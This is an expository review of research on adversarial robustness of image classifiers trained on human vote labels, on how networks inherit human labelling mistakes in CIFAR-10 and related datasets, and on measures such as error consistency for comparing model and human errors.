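A 32×32 colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In an adversarial attack, someone changes these numbers slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer while the picture looks almost the same to a person. The usual rule is that no number may change by more than a bound $\epsilon$, often 8. Within that limit the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most:

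$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, y\bigr).$$

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across inputs. If a class score were a weighted sum of the inputs, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction would change the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which grows with the number of inputs.

A one-step attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, then changes all the values at once. A repeated attack takes many smaller steps, recomputing the directions after each one and keeping the total change within the bound. It is usually stronger because the best directions change as the image changes.

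Peterson and colleagues attacked the pretrained networks that had continued training on either one-hot labels or human votes. They tried bounds from 4 to 8, found no significant differences and reported results for 4. The table lists the one-step attack results from the largest gain in accuracy to the largest drop. Each arrow leads from one-hot labels to human votes.

| Architecture | Change in accuracy (points) | Accuracy | Loss |
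|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | +12 | 17% → 29% | 6.3 → 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | +11 | 24% → 35% | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| ResNet | +8 | 15% → 23% | 6.1 → 3.1 |
| DenseNet | +2 | 17% → 19% | 6.9 → 3.0 |
| VGG | +1 | 7% → 8% | 7.9 → 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 0 | 39% → 39% | 4.0 → 2.1 |
| ResNext | −1 | 25% → 24% | 4.2 → 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | −3 | 22% → 19% | 5.7 → 2.8 |

Training on human votes raised accuracy in five of the eight architectures. Average accuracy rose from 21% to 25%, and average loss halved. Under the repeated attack, accuracy fell to 0% for every network trained on one-hot labels and 1% for every network trained on votes. The loss of the vote-trained networks rose more slowly and soon levelled off. The researchers conclude from this that networks that behave more like people take much more effort to attack successfully.

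The loss can fall without the network getting any more answers right, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If a network is wrong and gives the true class a probability of 0.0005, its loss is 7.6. If it is still wrong but less confident, and gives the true class 0.05, its loss is 3.0. Training PyramidNet on votes halved its loss after the attack but lowered its accuracy by three points.

The constant guess is useless as a classifier, but its loss stays at 2.3 under any attack. Six of the eight networks trained on votes had a higher loss when attacked. An attacker who wants a wrong answer only needs to change the top class, and the repeated attack did this on 99% of the pictures.

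Collins and colleagues ran the same kind of one-step attack and reported only the loss. It was 15.5 after training on one-hot labels, 10.2 with uniform labels on the 900 pictures and 8.8 with CIFAR-10H votes, so uninformative labels alone produced more than three quarters of the reduction achieved with the votes. In the separate comparison with label smoothing, smoothing gave a lower loss than CIFAR-10H votes on ordinary test pictures (7.0 against 8.6) but a higher one on the mostly contested pictures (9.4 against 8.3), with large uncertainty in both cases. They left out the repeated attack because its results were unstable. It is therefore unclear whether CIFAR-10H votes reduce the loss after an attack more than label smoothing does.

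### Stronger tests

Label smoothing has a similar history. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reported that smoothing, and a related method that keeps the class scores small, could outperform adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alters the training images at each step to fool the network, then teaches it to classify the altered images correctly.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, then tested a smoothed network against a wider range of attacks. They used the same architecture for all networks and a bound of 8. The "restarting attack" begins from 20 varied starting points. The last row uses pictures that the researchers had altered with an ordinary repeated attack to fool a different, normally trained network.

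| Test | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| One-step attack | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| Repeated attack, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Improved repeated attack | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Restarting attack | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| Pictures altered for another network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

Label smoothing scores higher than adversarial training under weaker attacks, but its accuracy falls almost to zero under stronger ones. The attack in the final row uses no information from the smoothed network, so its success shows that small changes that fool the network existed all along. Smoothing had only made them harder to find by following the gradient. Wide ResNet's gain from 24% to 35% is poor evidence of resistance because it comes from a one-step attack, the kind of test that overstated the smoothed network's resistance.

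The comparison with human votes is limited because the votes are far less soft than the smoothed labels. Fu and colleagues used a smoothing strength of 0.9, which leaves the labelled class a target of 0.19, and saw a marked effect only at strengths above 0.3. CIFAR-10H votes put about 95% on the top class on average. This difference may be why an ordinary repeated attack was enough to defeat the networks trained on votes.

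The standard test is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for networks trained on CIFAR-10H votes. A weaker attack with half the usual bound already reduced their accuracy to 1%, so they are very unlikely to do better against AutoAttack.

Adversarially trained networks do far better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the results of 98 such models for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.4%, and the best reached 75.3%, with 93.6% on unaltered pictures. However, the models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, whereas training on human votes causes no such loss.

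Soft labels might still add something to adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried several strengths of label smoothing and found only minor effects, with accuracy under attack between 50.3% and 51.3%, compared with 50.8% without smoothing. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports better results under AutoAttack from labels that the network itself refines during adversarial training. Labels based on human votes could also be worth trying, because *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors of classifiers, including attack-resistant ones, tend to fall on pictures with high disagreement in CIFAR-10H.

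Even people would not score 100% on this test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, then had three members of their team classify the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled it. If people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In about 280 of these (39%), the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

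## How a human confusion becomes a learned rule

A network can share a human mistake because it learned the mistake from people's labels, or because the pictures mislead it in the same way they mislead people. When a network treats a group of pictures alike, its prediction for them tends towards the average of their labels. Whether it learns a mistake from the labels therefore depends on how many of them are wrong and whether the wrong ones agree.

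### The share of the wrong class

If a picture plainly shows a deer, an ideal classifier would give deer a probability of 1. The table shows three possible sets of votes for such a picture. The row for slips assumes that 18% of answers are wrong, about the rate for single labels in CIFAR-10N, and that the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

| Errors in the votes | Deer | Horse | Other eight classes | Deer's lead |
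|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips only | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Smaller shared confusion | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Larger shared confusion | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.06 | none |

If slips are the only errors, a network that matches the votes becomes less confident but still answers deer. With the smaller shared confusion, it still answers deer but inherits a probability of 0.34 for horse. With the larger one, horse has more votes than deer, so the network answers horse.

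Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much of the correct class's true lead survives in the labels. If $\eta$ stands for the true class probabilities and $\tilde\eta$ for the label shares, their relative signal strength is

$$\mathcal{M} = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i - \tilde\eta_j}{\max_i \eta_i - \eta_j},$$

where 0/0 counts as infinite. For the plain deer, the denominator is 1 for every wrong class, so $\mathcal{M}$ equals the lead in the last column. It is 0 when a wrong class is ahead.

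A small error by the network can reverse a small lead. The network would have to move 0.40 of probability from deer to horse to misclassify the picture with slips, but only 0.13 to misclassify the one with the smaller shared confusion. In the worst-case analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the avoidable error after training on $n$ pictures shrinks in proportion to $1/(\mathcal{M}\sqrt{n})$, so learning from leads of 0.26 could take about nine times as many pictures as learning from leads of 0.80.

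More training pictures don't help when the most common label for a picture is wrong. If this is true for a share $\epsilon$ of all pictures, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an extra error below $\frac{K-1}{K}\epsilon$ without further assumptions, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this bound equals nine tenths of the affected pictures.

Votes can closely match the true probabilities and still give the wrong answer. If the true probabilities are 0.52 for deer and 0.48 for horse, and the votes reverse them, the KL divergence is only 0.003, but the top label changes from deer to horse. For the plain deer with slips, the divergence is 0.20, yet the top label is still correct.

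Evenly spread slips also leave the answer unchanged on pictures that are truly ambiguous. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, show that if a share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong in this way, class $k$ ends up with the share

$$\tilde\eta_k = \left(1 - \frac{K\epsilon}{K-1}\right)\eta_k + \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}.$$

If there are ten classes and 18% of labels are slips, true probabilities of 0.55 for deer and 0.45 for horse become label shares of 0.46 and 0.38. All the gaps between classes shrink by the same factor, so the classes keep their order until 90% of the labels are slips.

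The correct class of a plain picture loses its lead at a lower error rate when the errors go to fewer classes. If an error rate of $\epsilon$ is spread evenly over $s$ wrong classes, each gets $\epsilon/s$, and the correct class stays ahead only while $1-\epsilon > \epsilon/s$. The error rate must therefore stay below 50% for one wrong class, 67% for two and 83% for five. Oyen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 labels in this way and trained networks with several methods. The table gives the test accuracy, on correctly labelled pictures, of the networks trained with mixup.

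| Wrong classes that receive the errors | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.6% | 77.8% | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| Two | 90.5% | 86.3% | 64.3% | 4.6% |
| Five | 90.7% | 85.0% | 76.0% | 28.2% |

Accuracy drops sharply near the predicted limits. When 60% of each class's labels name the same wrong class, the network mostly gives that wrong answer, so its accuracy is close to zero.

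These limits apply to pictures with one certain answer. On an ambiguous picture, a much weaker confusion can change the answer if it runs mainly in one direction. Suppose people call a deer a horse 20% of the time but never call a horse a deer. True probabilities of 0.55 for deer and 0.45 for horse then become 0.44 and 0.56. Zhu and colleagues prove that evenly spread errors are the only kind that preserves the best answer for every picture. In CIFAR-10N people do favour horse over deer, so the answer could change from deer to horse in some close cases.

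### Mistakes that follow the picture

Researchers call wrong labels in a training set label noise. In class-dependent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, so every deer is equally likely to get the label horse. In image-dependent noise, the chance also depends on what the picture looks like:

$$P(\tilde y \mid y, x) = P(\tilde y \mid y) \ \text{ (class-dependent)}, \qquad P(\tilde y \mid y, x) \neq P(\tilde y \mid y) \ \text{ (image-dependent)}.$$

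Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its true class and $\tilde y$ the label it received. In an invented example, a quarter of all deer pictures show the animal from the side with no antlers visible. The table shows how often people label the deer as horses under each kind of noise.

| Deer pictures | Share of all deer | Class-dependent noise | Image-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side view, no antlers | 25% | 20% | 65% |
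| All others | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| All deer | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Both kinds of noise give the same confusion matrix. With class-dependent noise, however, nothing about a deer picture helps predict whether it is labeled horse. The best a network can do is output 0.80 for deer and 0.20 for horse on every deer picture, so its top answer is always correct.

With image-dependent noise, the network can lower its loss by detecting when a deer is seen from the side and has no antlers, because those features predict the label "horse". It thus learns people's mistake as a rule that links these features to the wrong class. Its loss is lowest when it gives such pictures a 0.65 probability of being a horse, so it classifies a quarter of all deer as horses, including new ones that nobody has labelled.

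The framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* helps show which errors can have this effect. It writes the error that annotator $i$ makes on item $j$ at trial $t$ as $\beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$, where $\beta_j$ comes from the item, $\rho_i$ from the annotator's lasting tendencies and $\sigma_{ijt}$ from passing states such as fatigue. If researchers assign pictures to annotators at random, only $\beta_j$ stays tied to a picture regardless of who labels it. Because $\beta_j$ covers both ambiguous and misleading pictures, a network can learn from either.

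Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, measure how strongly noise depends on the image. They take each picture's label distribution $\bar p_i$, subtract the average distribution $\bar p_{y_i}$ of its class, and average the squared distances:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \bar p_i - \bar p_{y_i} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The result is 0 for class-dependent noise. In the deer example, the image-dependent noise scores 0.135.

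To create such noise, Islam and colleagues degraded CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, fog, pixel noise and similar effects, then used four networks to label them. All 45 versions scored above zero. Stronger degradation did not always raise the score, because the networks began to give very different pictures the same label. Heavy pixel noise led to more frog labels, and blur often led to more cat labels.

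Mild weather and digital effects gave the label distributions closest to CIFAR-10H, closer than those of an existing artificial benchmark that uses imperfect networks on undamaged pictures. This suggests that loss of visible detail explains part of human disagreement, but people and networks could produce similar distributions without being misled by the same details.

The damage also depends on where the wrong labels fall. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial points in ten groups. Wrong labels deep inside a group lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, while those near the border between two groups did less harm. Labels near a border are already mixed, and errors there move the border only a little, but errors deep inside a group can create a new border. A shared confusion can also create a new border if the pictures that mislead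 people are easy to tell apart by their features.

### Why one wrong label is not enough

A single wrong label has little influence on how a network classifies other pictures, because correct labels on similar pictures outweigh it. Suppose a network treats 20 deer pictures alike, each picture has one label, and slips make 18% of labels wrong. Only about one such group in 900 would have ten or more wrong labels, and even those would be spread over the nine other classes. To learn a confusion as a rule, the network needs many similar pictures with the same wrong label.

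The influence of the majority is visible early in training. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) reports that when networks were trained on the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, their confidence in the true class usually rose fastest at first, even on pictures with wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes two stages: a network first learns what pictures of a class have in common, then fits the wrong labels. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the network's agreement with wrong labels fell at first and then rose to 100%.

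To fit an isolated wrong label, the network has to memorise details that set that picture apart. This can still make it less accurate on other pictures. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 after replacing 60% of the labels with randomly chosen ones. After 40 passes through the data, it had fitted almost all the wrong labels and was only 48.1% accurate on test pictures. When they removed the labels their detection method flagged and trained again, accuracy rose to 94.7%.

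Evenly spread labelling mistakes are harmless to accuracy only if the network learns the share of each label rather than the individual labels. Human label distributions make this easier because one mistake among 51 votes changes a picture's target by only about 0.02, which leaves little to memorise. Adding voters does not dilute a shared confusion in this way, because most of them make the same mistake.

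Researchers can also trace an error back to the training pictures that contributed to it. An influence function estimates how much each training picture raises or lowers the loss on a given test picture. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) applied this method to a network trained on MNIST digits, some of them deliberately mislabelled. For one misclassified digit, the ten training pictures estimated to raise the loss most all came from the mislabelled group.

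The same test gave a less clear result on chest X-rays. Three of the ten most harmful pictures were mislabelled, compared with 20% of the whole training set, and chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. Each result concerns a single test picture, so the two illustrate how several wrong labels can act together but not how often this happens.

Networks seem to need less memorisation to learn human labelling mistakes than random ones. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) measures how much information a picture and its label contribute to a network's weights. In CIFAR-10N, wrong majority labels contributed more information than correct labels but less than randomly changed ones. We would expect this if some of the same mistakes also appeared in the labels of other pictures.

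### Wrong labels that networks predict without seeing them

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, tested directly whether networks memorise wrong human labels or learn them from other pictures. They used the Random 1 labels of CIFAR-10N, which give one human answer per picture. For a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, they define memorisation as

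$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where $h$ is a network from a randomly started training run. They call the two terms the inclusion probability and the exclusion probability. A label with values of 0.9 and 0.1 has a memorisation score of 0.8, because the network predicts it only after seeing it.

Retraining networks with and without each picture would take far too long, so Lim and colleagues pooled all the wrong labels with an equal number of correct ones. They then trained 1,500 standard ResNet34 networks, each without a random 30% of the pool. Any given label was therefore left out for about 450 networks and included for about 1,050, enough to estimate the exclusion probability to within about two percentage points. Each network still trained on about 70% of the other wrong labels, so it could learn a mistake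 from similar pictures.

They repeated the procedure with artificial class-dependent noise that had the same confusion matrix as the human labels. A larger share of the artificial errors than of the human errors had low memorisation scores. They had expected the opposite, because networks could learn some of the human errors as patterns.

The explanation is that a low score can arise in two ways:

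| Inclusion probability | Exclusion probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The network memorised the label |
| High | High | The network predicts the label even without training on it |
| Low | Low | The network did not learn the label |

Many artificial errors had low scores because the networks never learned them. Human errors more often had high values for both probabilities, as correct labels usually do. Lim and colleagues singled out wrong human labels for which both exceeded 0.6, which means that the network gave the annotator's wrong answer in more than 60% of the training runs that left out the picture. They show the difference between human and artificial errors in scatter plots but give no count, so it is unclear how common such labels are.

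They then looked at how the pictures are represented in CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. On a two-dimensional map of these lists, the wrongly labelled pictures formed small clusters inside the larger cluster of their true class, most clearly for deer and cats. The wrong label was often that of the nearest other class. For example, a tight group of deer had the label horse, and a group of airplanes had the labels ship or bird.

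Lim and colleagues caution that the deer in their examples look like moose and may be mislabelled or unlike the rest of the dataset. Moose belong to the deer family, so deer is still the best of the ten classes and horse is a mistake. But the mistake is about an animal that has no class of its own and looks quite unlike a typical deer. The clusters are also approximate, because the mapping method, t-SNE, preserves which pictures are close neighbours better than the distances between groups.

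A high exclusion probability has another possible explanation. A network trained only on correct labels might also mistake a moose for a horse, because it has seen few moose. The artificial noise doesn't rule this out, because it falls on randomly chosen deer and would rarely coincide with the pictures that networks find difficult. A comparison with the same architecture trained on the ground-truth labels could settle the question, but Lim and colleagues do not report one.

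### What human errors cost in accuracy

Accuracy helps distinguish the two explanations. If human labels contained only mistakes that a network would make anyway, training on them would barely lower its accuracy. Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on ground-truth labels, on human labels, and on artificial class-dependent noise with the same confusion matrix as the human labels. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures. The figures for artificial noise were calculated from the gaps they report.

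| Training labels | Human errors | Artificial errors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, Aggregate | 87.8% | 92.1% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 85.0% | 91.0% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, Random 2 | 86.5% | 91.0% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, Random 3 | 85.2% | 91.0% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 77.7% | 86.7% | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.5% | 56.7% | 1.2 |

With ground-truth labels, the CIFAR-10 networks reached 92.9% accuracy. The artificial version of Random 1 lowered this by 1.9 points, and the human version lowered it by 7.9, about four times as much. The two sets have the same number of errors between the same classes, so the difference must come from which pictures are mislabelled. This is strong evidence that networks learn something harmful from the arrangement of human errors. The largest gap comes from the deliberately noisy Worst set, so it is less typical of ordinary labelling.

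Wei and colleagues also tracked memorisation during training, counting a picture as memorised if the network gave any class a probability above 0.95. Networks memorised wrongly labelled pictures more easily when the errors were human than when they were artificial. The researchers attribute this to people mislabelling pictures that are misleading or ambiguous.

Lim and colleagues define memorisation differently. A network can be 95% confident in a label because it memorised that picture or because many similar pictures have the same label. The only way to tell which is to leave the picture out of training. The confidence result therefore shows that human errors are easier to fit, which is consistent with a learned rule but could have other causes.

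On CIFAR-100, the gap was only 1.2 points, and for several other training methods the human errors did slightly less harm than the artificial ones. This may be because each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training pictures, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so a model has fewer examples from which to learn a mistake about a particular kind of picture. Also, some supposed errors correctly name a second object in the picture.

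The training method matters on CIFAR-10 too, and networks can avoid learning human errors even when those errors depend on the picture. With DivideMix, which treats pictures with suspicious labels as unlabelled, the accuracy gap between human and artificial errors on the three Random sets was at most 0.4 points. With ELR, which keeps a network close to its early predictions, accuracy was 0.5 to 1.0 points higher with human errors than with artificial ones.

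Lim and colleagues also isolated the effect of clustering in a further experiment. They chose random centres inside each class on the CLIP map and gave all pictures within a set distance of a centre the label of the nearest other class. For comparison, they placed the same amount of label noise near the boundaries between classes.

| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Noise near boundaries | Noise in clusters |
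|---|---|---|
| 35% | 84.4% | 75.4% |
| 70% | 46.6% | 27.2% |

At the same overall rate of label errors, ordinary training did much worse when the errors were clustered. In the first row, a network that learned every altered cluster as a rule and made no other mistakes would have misclassified about 35% of the test pictures. The actual figure was 25%, so the network probably learned many of the clusters but not all of them. These clusters are harsher than human confusions, because every picture in them has a wrong label.

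As a remedy, the researchers replaced part of each label with the proportions of each label among the 100 most similar pictures. This neighbourhood has to be larger than the cluster of mislabelled pictures, or it will contain only the same mistake. With 35% clustered noise, adding this step to the best existing method they tested raised accuracy from 91.7% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.3% to 58.8% on CIFAR-100.

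### Networks that start with better features

The networks in Wei and colleagues' experiments had to learn their visual features from the same mislabeled pictures. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by using DINOv2, a large network that had already learned visual features without labels. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, without correcting for wrong labels.

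This simple method reached 98.8% accuracy with the Random 1 labels and 95.7% with the Worst labels. The Random 1 result is almost 14 points higher than the result Wei and colleagues got with a ResNet-34. Wrong labels could not distort the features, and a linear classifier has limited freedom to separate a small cluster of deer from the rest of the class. Much better features also raise accuracy in general, so not all of the difference is due to resistance to human errors.

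Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong class is the most likely label for at most 4% of pictures, even in the Worst labels. They base this on the predictions of two linear classifiers, one trained on correct labels and one on human labels, and call it a conjecture. A linear classifier could miss small clusters of pictures on which most people make the same mistake, so the true share might be higher.

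Li and colleagues found similar results with a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then trained on the Random 1 labels. After two passes through the data, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one 99.3% of the time. The network had not yet learned most of the human mistakes as rules, because the wrong labels would then have had low losses too. By the fortieth pass, it had fitted nearly all of them, and its test accuracy was 91.0%. Removing the suspicious labels and retraining raised this to 95.6%, so much of the lost accuracy came from errors the network had fitted late.

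Even in this network, human errors were harder to detect than artificial ones. The detection method works out how each picture's label would change the network's weights, compares that change with the typical pattern for every class, and flags the label if another class fits better. The table shows roughly what share of the wrong labels the method found after 40 passes, calculated from the number of flags and their precision.

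| Source of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Labels that are wrong | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| Random, spread evenly | 20.3% | 94% |
| Fixed similar class, such as deer to horse | 20.1% | 85% |
| Human, Random 1 | 16.5% | 68% |

Errors between similar classes are harder to find than random errors, and human errors are harder still. This is probably because people make them on particular pictures, although the fixed pairs of similar classes do not exactly reproduce the human confusion matrix.

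Li and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained a network on one randomly drawn vote per CIFAR-10H picture. About 62% of the wrong labels were on pictures where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. The method detected 39% of the wrong labels on the easier pictures but only 11% to 18% of those on the harder ones. Wrong votes on easy pictures are more likely to be slips, and they stand out against the correct labels on similar pictures. Hard pictures may show too little detail for the network to tell which labels are wrong, or many similar pictures may have the same mistake.

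## Testing whether models make people's mistakes

If a classifier has inherited people's mistakes, its outputs should resemble theirs, but several common measures of resemblance do not measure mistakes. An inherited mistake is a wrong top answer, so only confusion matrix similarity and error consistency, computed on wrong answers, can test for it.

| Measure | What it compares | Compares picture by picture? | Looks at wrong answers? |
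|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | probabilities for all classes | yes | no |
| Correlation of uncertainty | the network's confidence and people's doubt | yes | no |
| Similarity of confusion matrices | how often each class gets each answer | no | yes |
| Error consistency | whether each answer is right or wrong | yes | yes, but not which wrong class |

### Matching people's probabilities and doubts

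KL divergence falls whenever a network's probabilities move closer to the votes, even on pictures that people and the network both get right. Cross-entropy against human labels differs from it only by a constant. Peterson and colleagues use this cross-entropy to measure the "reasonableness" of a network's errors, but temperature scaling can improve it without changing any of the network's answers.

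Collins and colleagues also score their networks against held-out human labels. They acknowledge that annotators can be wrong, and use the labels to check how well a network handles ambiguous pictures. This is reasonable, but it measures how closely the network's probabilities match people's rather than whether it chooses the same labels they do.

Correlation of uncertainty measures whether a network is less confident on the pictures that people doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues measured people's doubt about a digit as the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once. They took the network's confidence from the last five of 40 passes through the training data and averaged it over six runs. The table gives the rank correlation between doubt and confidence for LeNet. It would be −1 if confidence always fell as doubt rose, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

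| Training labels | MNIST | Blended digits |
|---|---|---|
| Human label distribution | −0.70 | −0.68 |
| New majority label | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Labels generated by a network | not used | −0.09 |

The networks trained on human distributions tracked people's uncertainty most closely, and the difference was larger still for the two simpler networks on MNIST (−0.62 and −0.71, against −0.34 and −0.36 with majority labels). On blended digits that people disagreed about, LeNet's average confidence was 0.61 with human distributions and 0.73 with majority labels. On unanimous ones it was 0.89 and 0.92, so training on human distributions lowered confidence mostly on the digits people disagreed about. With network-generated labels, confidence was nearly the same on disputed digits (0.82) and unanimous ones (0.84).

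This is good evidence that networks can inherit people's uncertainty, with two qualifications. First, Pavlovic and colleagues used dataset cartography, which tracks a network's confidence on its training images. An image with more "unsure" answers usually has a softer target, so a network that simply fits its targets will show the correlation. The lower KL divergence on test images is better evidence that the uncertainty carries over to new images. Second, a network trained on majority labels, which leave out how unsure the annotators were, still reached a correlation of −0.47. Much of the correlation comes from badly written digits being hard for both people and networks.

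### Similar confusion matrices

A confusion matrix records wrong answers. If a network trained on human votes calls deer horses about as often as people do, the votes may not be the reason, because networks trained without votes also produce similar matrices.

*Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* describes a network trained without labels on CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those of CIFAR-10. The network learned only to represent two altered copies of one picture similarly and different pictures differently. The researchers then averaged its internal representations of ten examples from each CIFAR-10 class and assigned every other picture to the class with the nearest average. The resulting confusion matrix had a rank correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with the human one from CIFAR-10H.

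Correct answers may account for part of this. They fill the ten diagonal cells of the matrix and are by far the most frequent answers for both people and networks. If the comparison included those cells, they alone would give a correlation of about 0.27, even with no relation among the other 90. The rest must come from the pictures and the classes; for example, a network can learn that deer look like horses without help from annotators.

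Pictures that contain several objects are another source of shared confusions. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to name the main object in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their answers with those of a standard network. They sorted ImageNet's thousand classes into 11 broad groups and found that people and the network confused some of the same unrelated groups, largely those whose objects often appear together in one photograph. Naming the second object in such a picture is not a misperception, whether a person or a network does it.

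Tsipras and colleagues also found that when a network disagreed with the recorded label, annotators were more likely to accept its answer as valid if the network was more accurate overall. The networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, so a network's wrong answers can become more acceptable to people even if it isn't trained on vote shares.

The direction of confusions might be more informative, since people call deer horses more often than they call horses deer. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared such asymmetries in people and networks. It used about 83,000 human answers to photographs from 16 classes, distorted in twelve ways, including noise, rotation and low contrast.

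Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of pictures of class $i$ that receive the answer $j$. If 12% of deer get the answer horse and 4% of horses get the answer deer, the difference $|C_{ij} - C_{ji}|$ for this pair is 0.08. Caglar and colleagues define the breadth of the confusions as the share of class pairs with a nonzero difference, and their strength as the average difference among those pairs.

| Classifier | Breadth | Strength |
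|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People's one-way confusions, in which they mistake one class for another more often than the reverse, are weak but spread across many pairs of classes, while networks' are stronger and limited to fewer pairs. Networks also tend to assign many pictures to the same few classes, and these classes change much more from one distortion to the next than they do for people. Training networks on distorted pictures weakened their one-way confusions to the human level or below, but the confusions still covered far fewer pairs of classes than people's.

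The result for strength is more reliable than the one for breadth. A single stray answer can make a pair count towards breadth, so breadth grows with the number of answers collected. Caglar and colleagues found that individual people had lower breadth than the whole group for this reason. For strength, every individual scored between 0.024 and 0.043, while standard networks and those trained from scratch on distorted pictures scored between 0.121 and 0.154.

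None of these networks was trained on human vote shares, and Caglar and colleagues leave networks trained to match human similarity judgments to later work. Their results are therefore a baseline for testing whether training on votes passes on human confusions. If it does, a network's one-way confusions should become weaker and spread over more pairs of classes. This test uses only the network's top answers, so calibration cannot affect it.

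### Error consistency

Two classifiers can have identical confusion matrices and never err on the same picture. If each mistakes 100 of 1,000 deer for horses, they may mistake the same hundred or two separate hundreds. Error consistency compares them picture by picture. It counts an agreement when both are right or both are wrong, then corrects for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance:

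$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies. The score is 0 when agreement is at the chance level and 1 when both err on exactly the same pictures. Suppose a person and a model classify 100 pictures:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
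| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pictures, so $p_o = 0.80$. Chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.23 .$$

The model and the person both make errors on five of the same pictures, whereas unrelated errors would coincide on two. If all ten of the model's errors were among the person's twenty, the score would be only 0.62, because the person would still make ten errors that the model does not. A model that is much more accurate than people therefore cannot score close to 1, even if people also make every mistake it makes.

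Error consistency ignores which wrong answer was given. On the five pictures that both got wrong, the person may have answered horse and the model frog. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore add misclassification agreement, which measures how often two classifiers choose the same wrong class when both are wrong. The two measures diverged when the researchers severely reduced the contrast of photographs, because people failed on much the same pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answers. A model has inherited a human decision only if it chooses the same wrong class as people do on the same picture.

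Error consistency can also be high because a test mixes easy and hard pictures. Suppose a person and a model each get 95% right on the easy half of a set and 10% right on the other, heavily distorted half, and their errors are unrelated within each half. Over the whole set, they agree on 86% of pictures, chance agreement is 50%, and error consistency is 0.72. Xu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by grouping distortions by how much they lower human accuracy and comparing people with models within each group.

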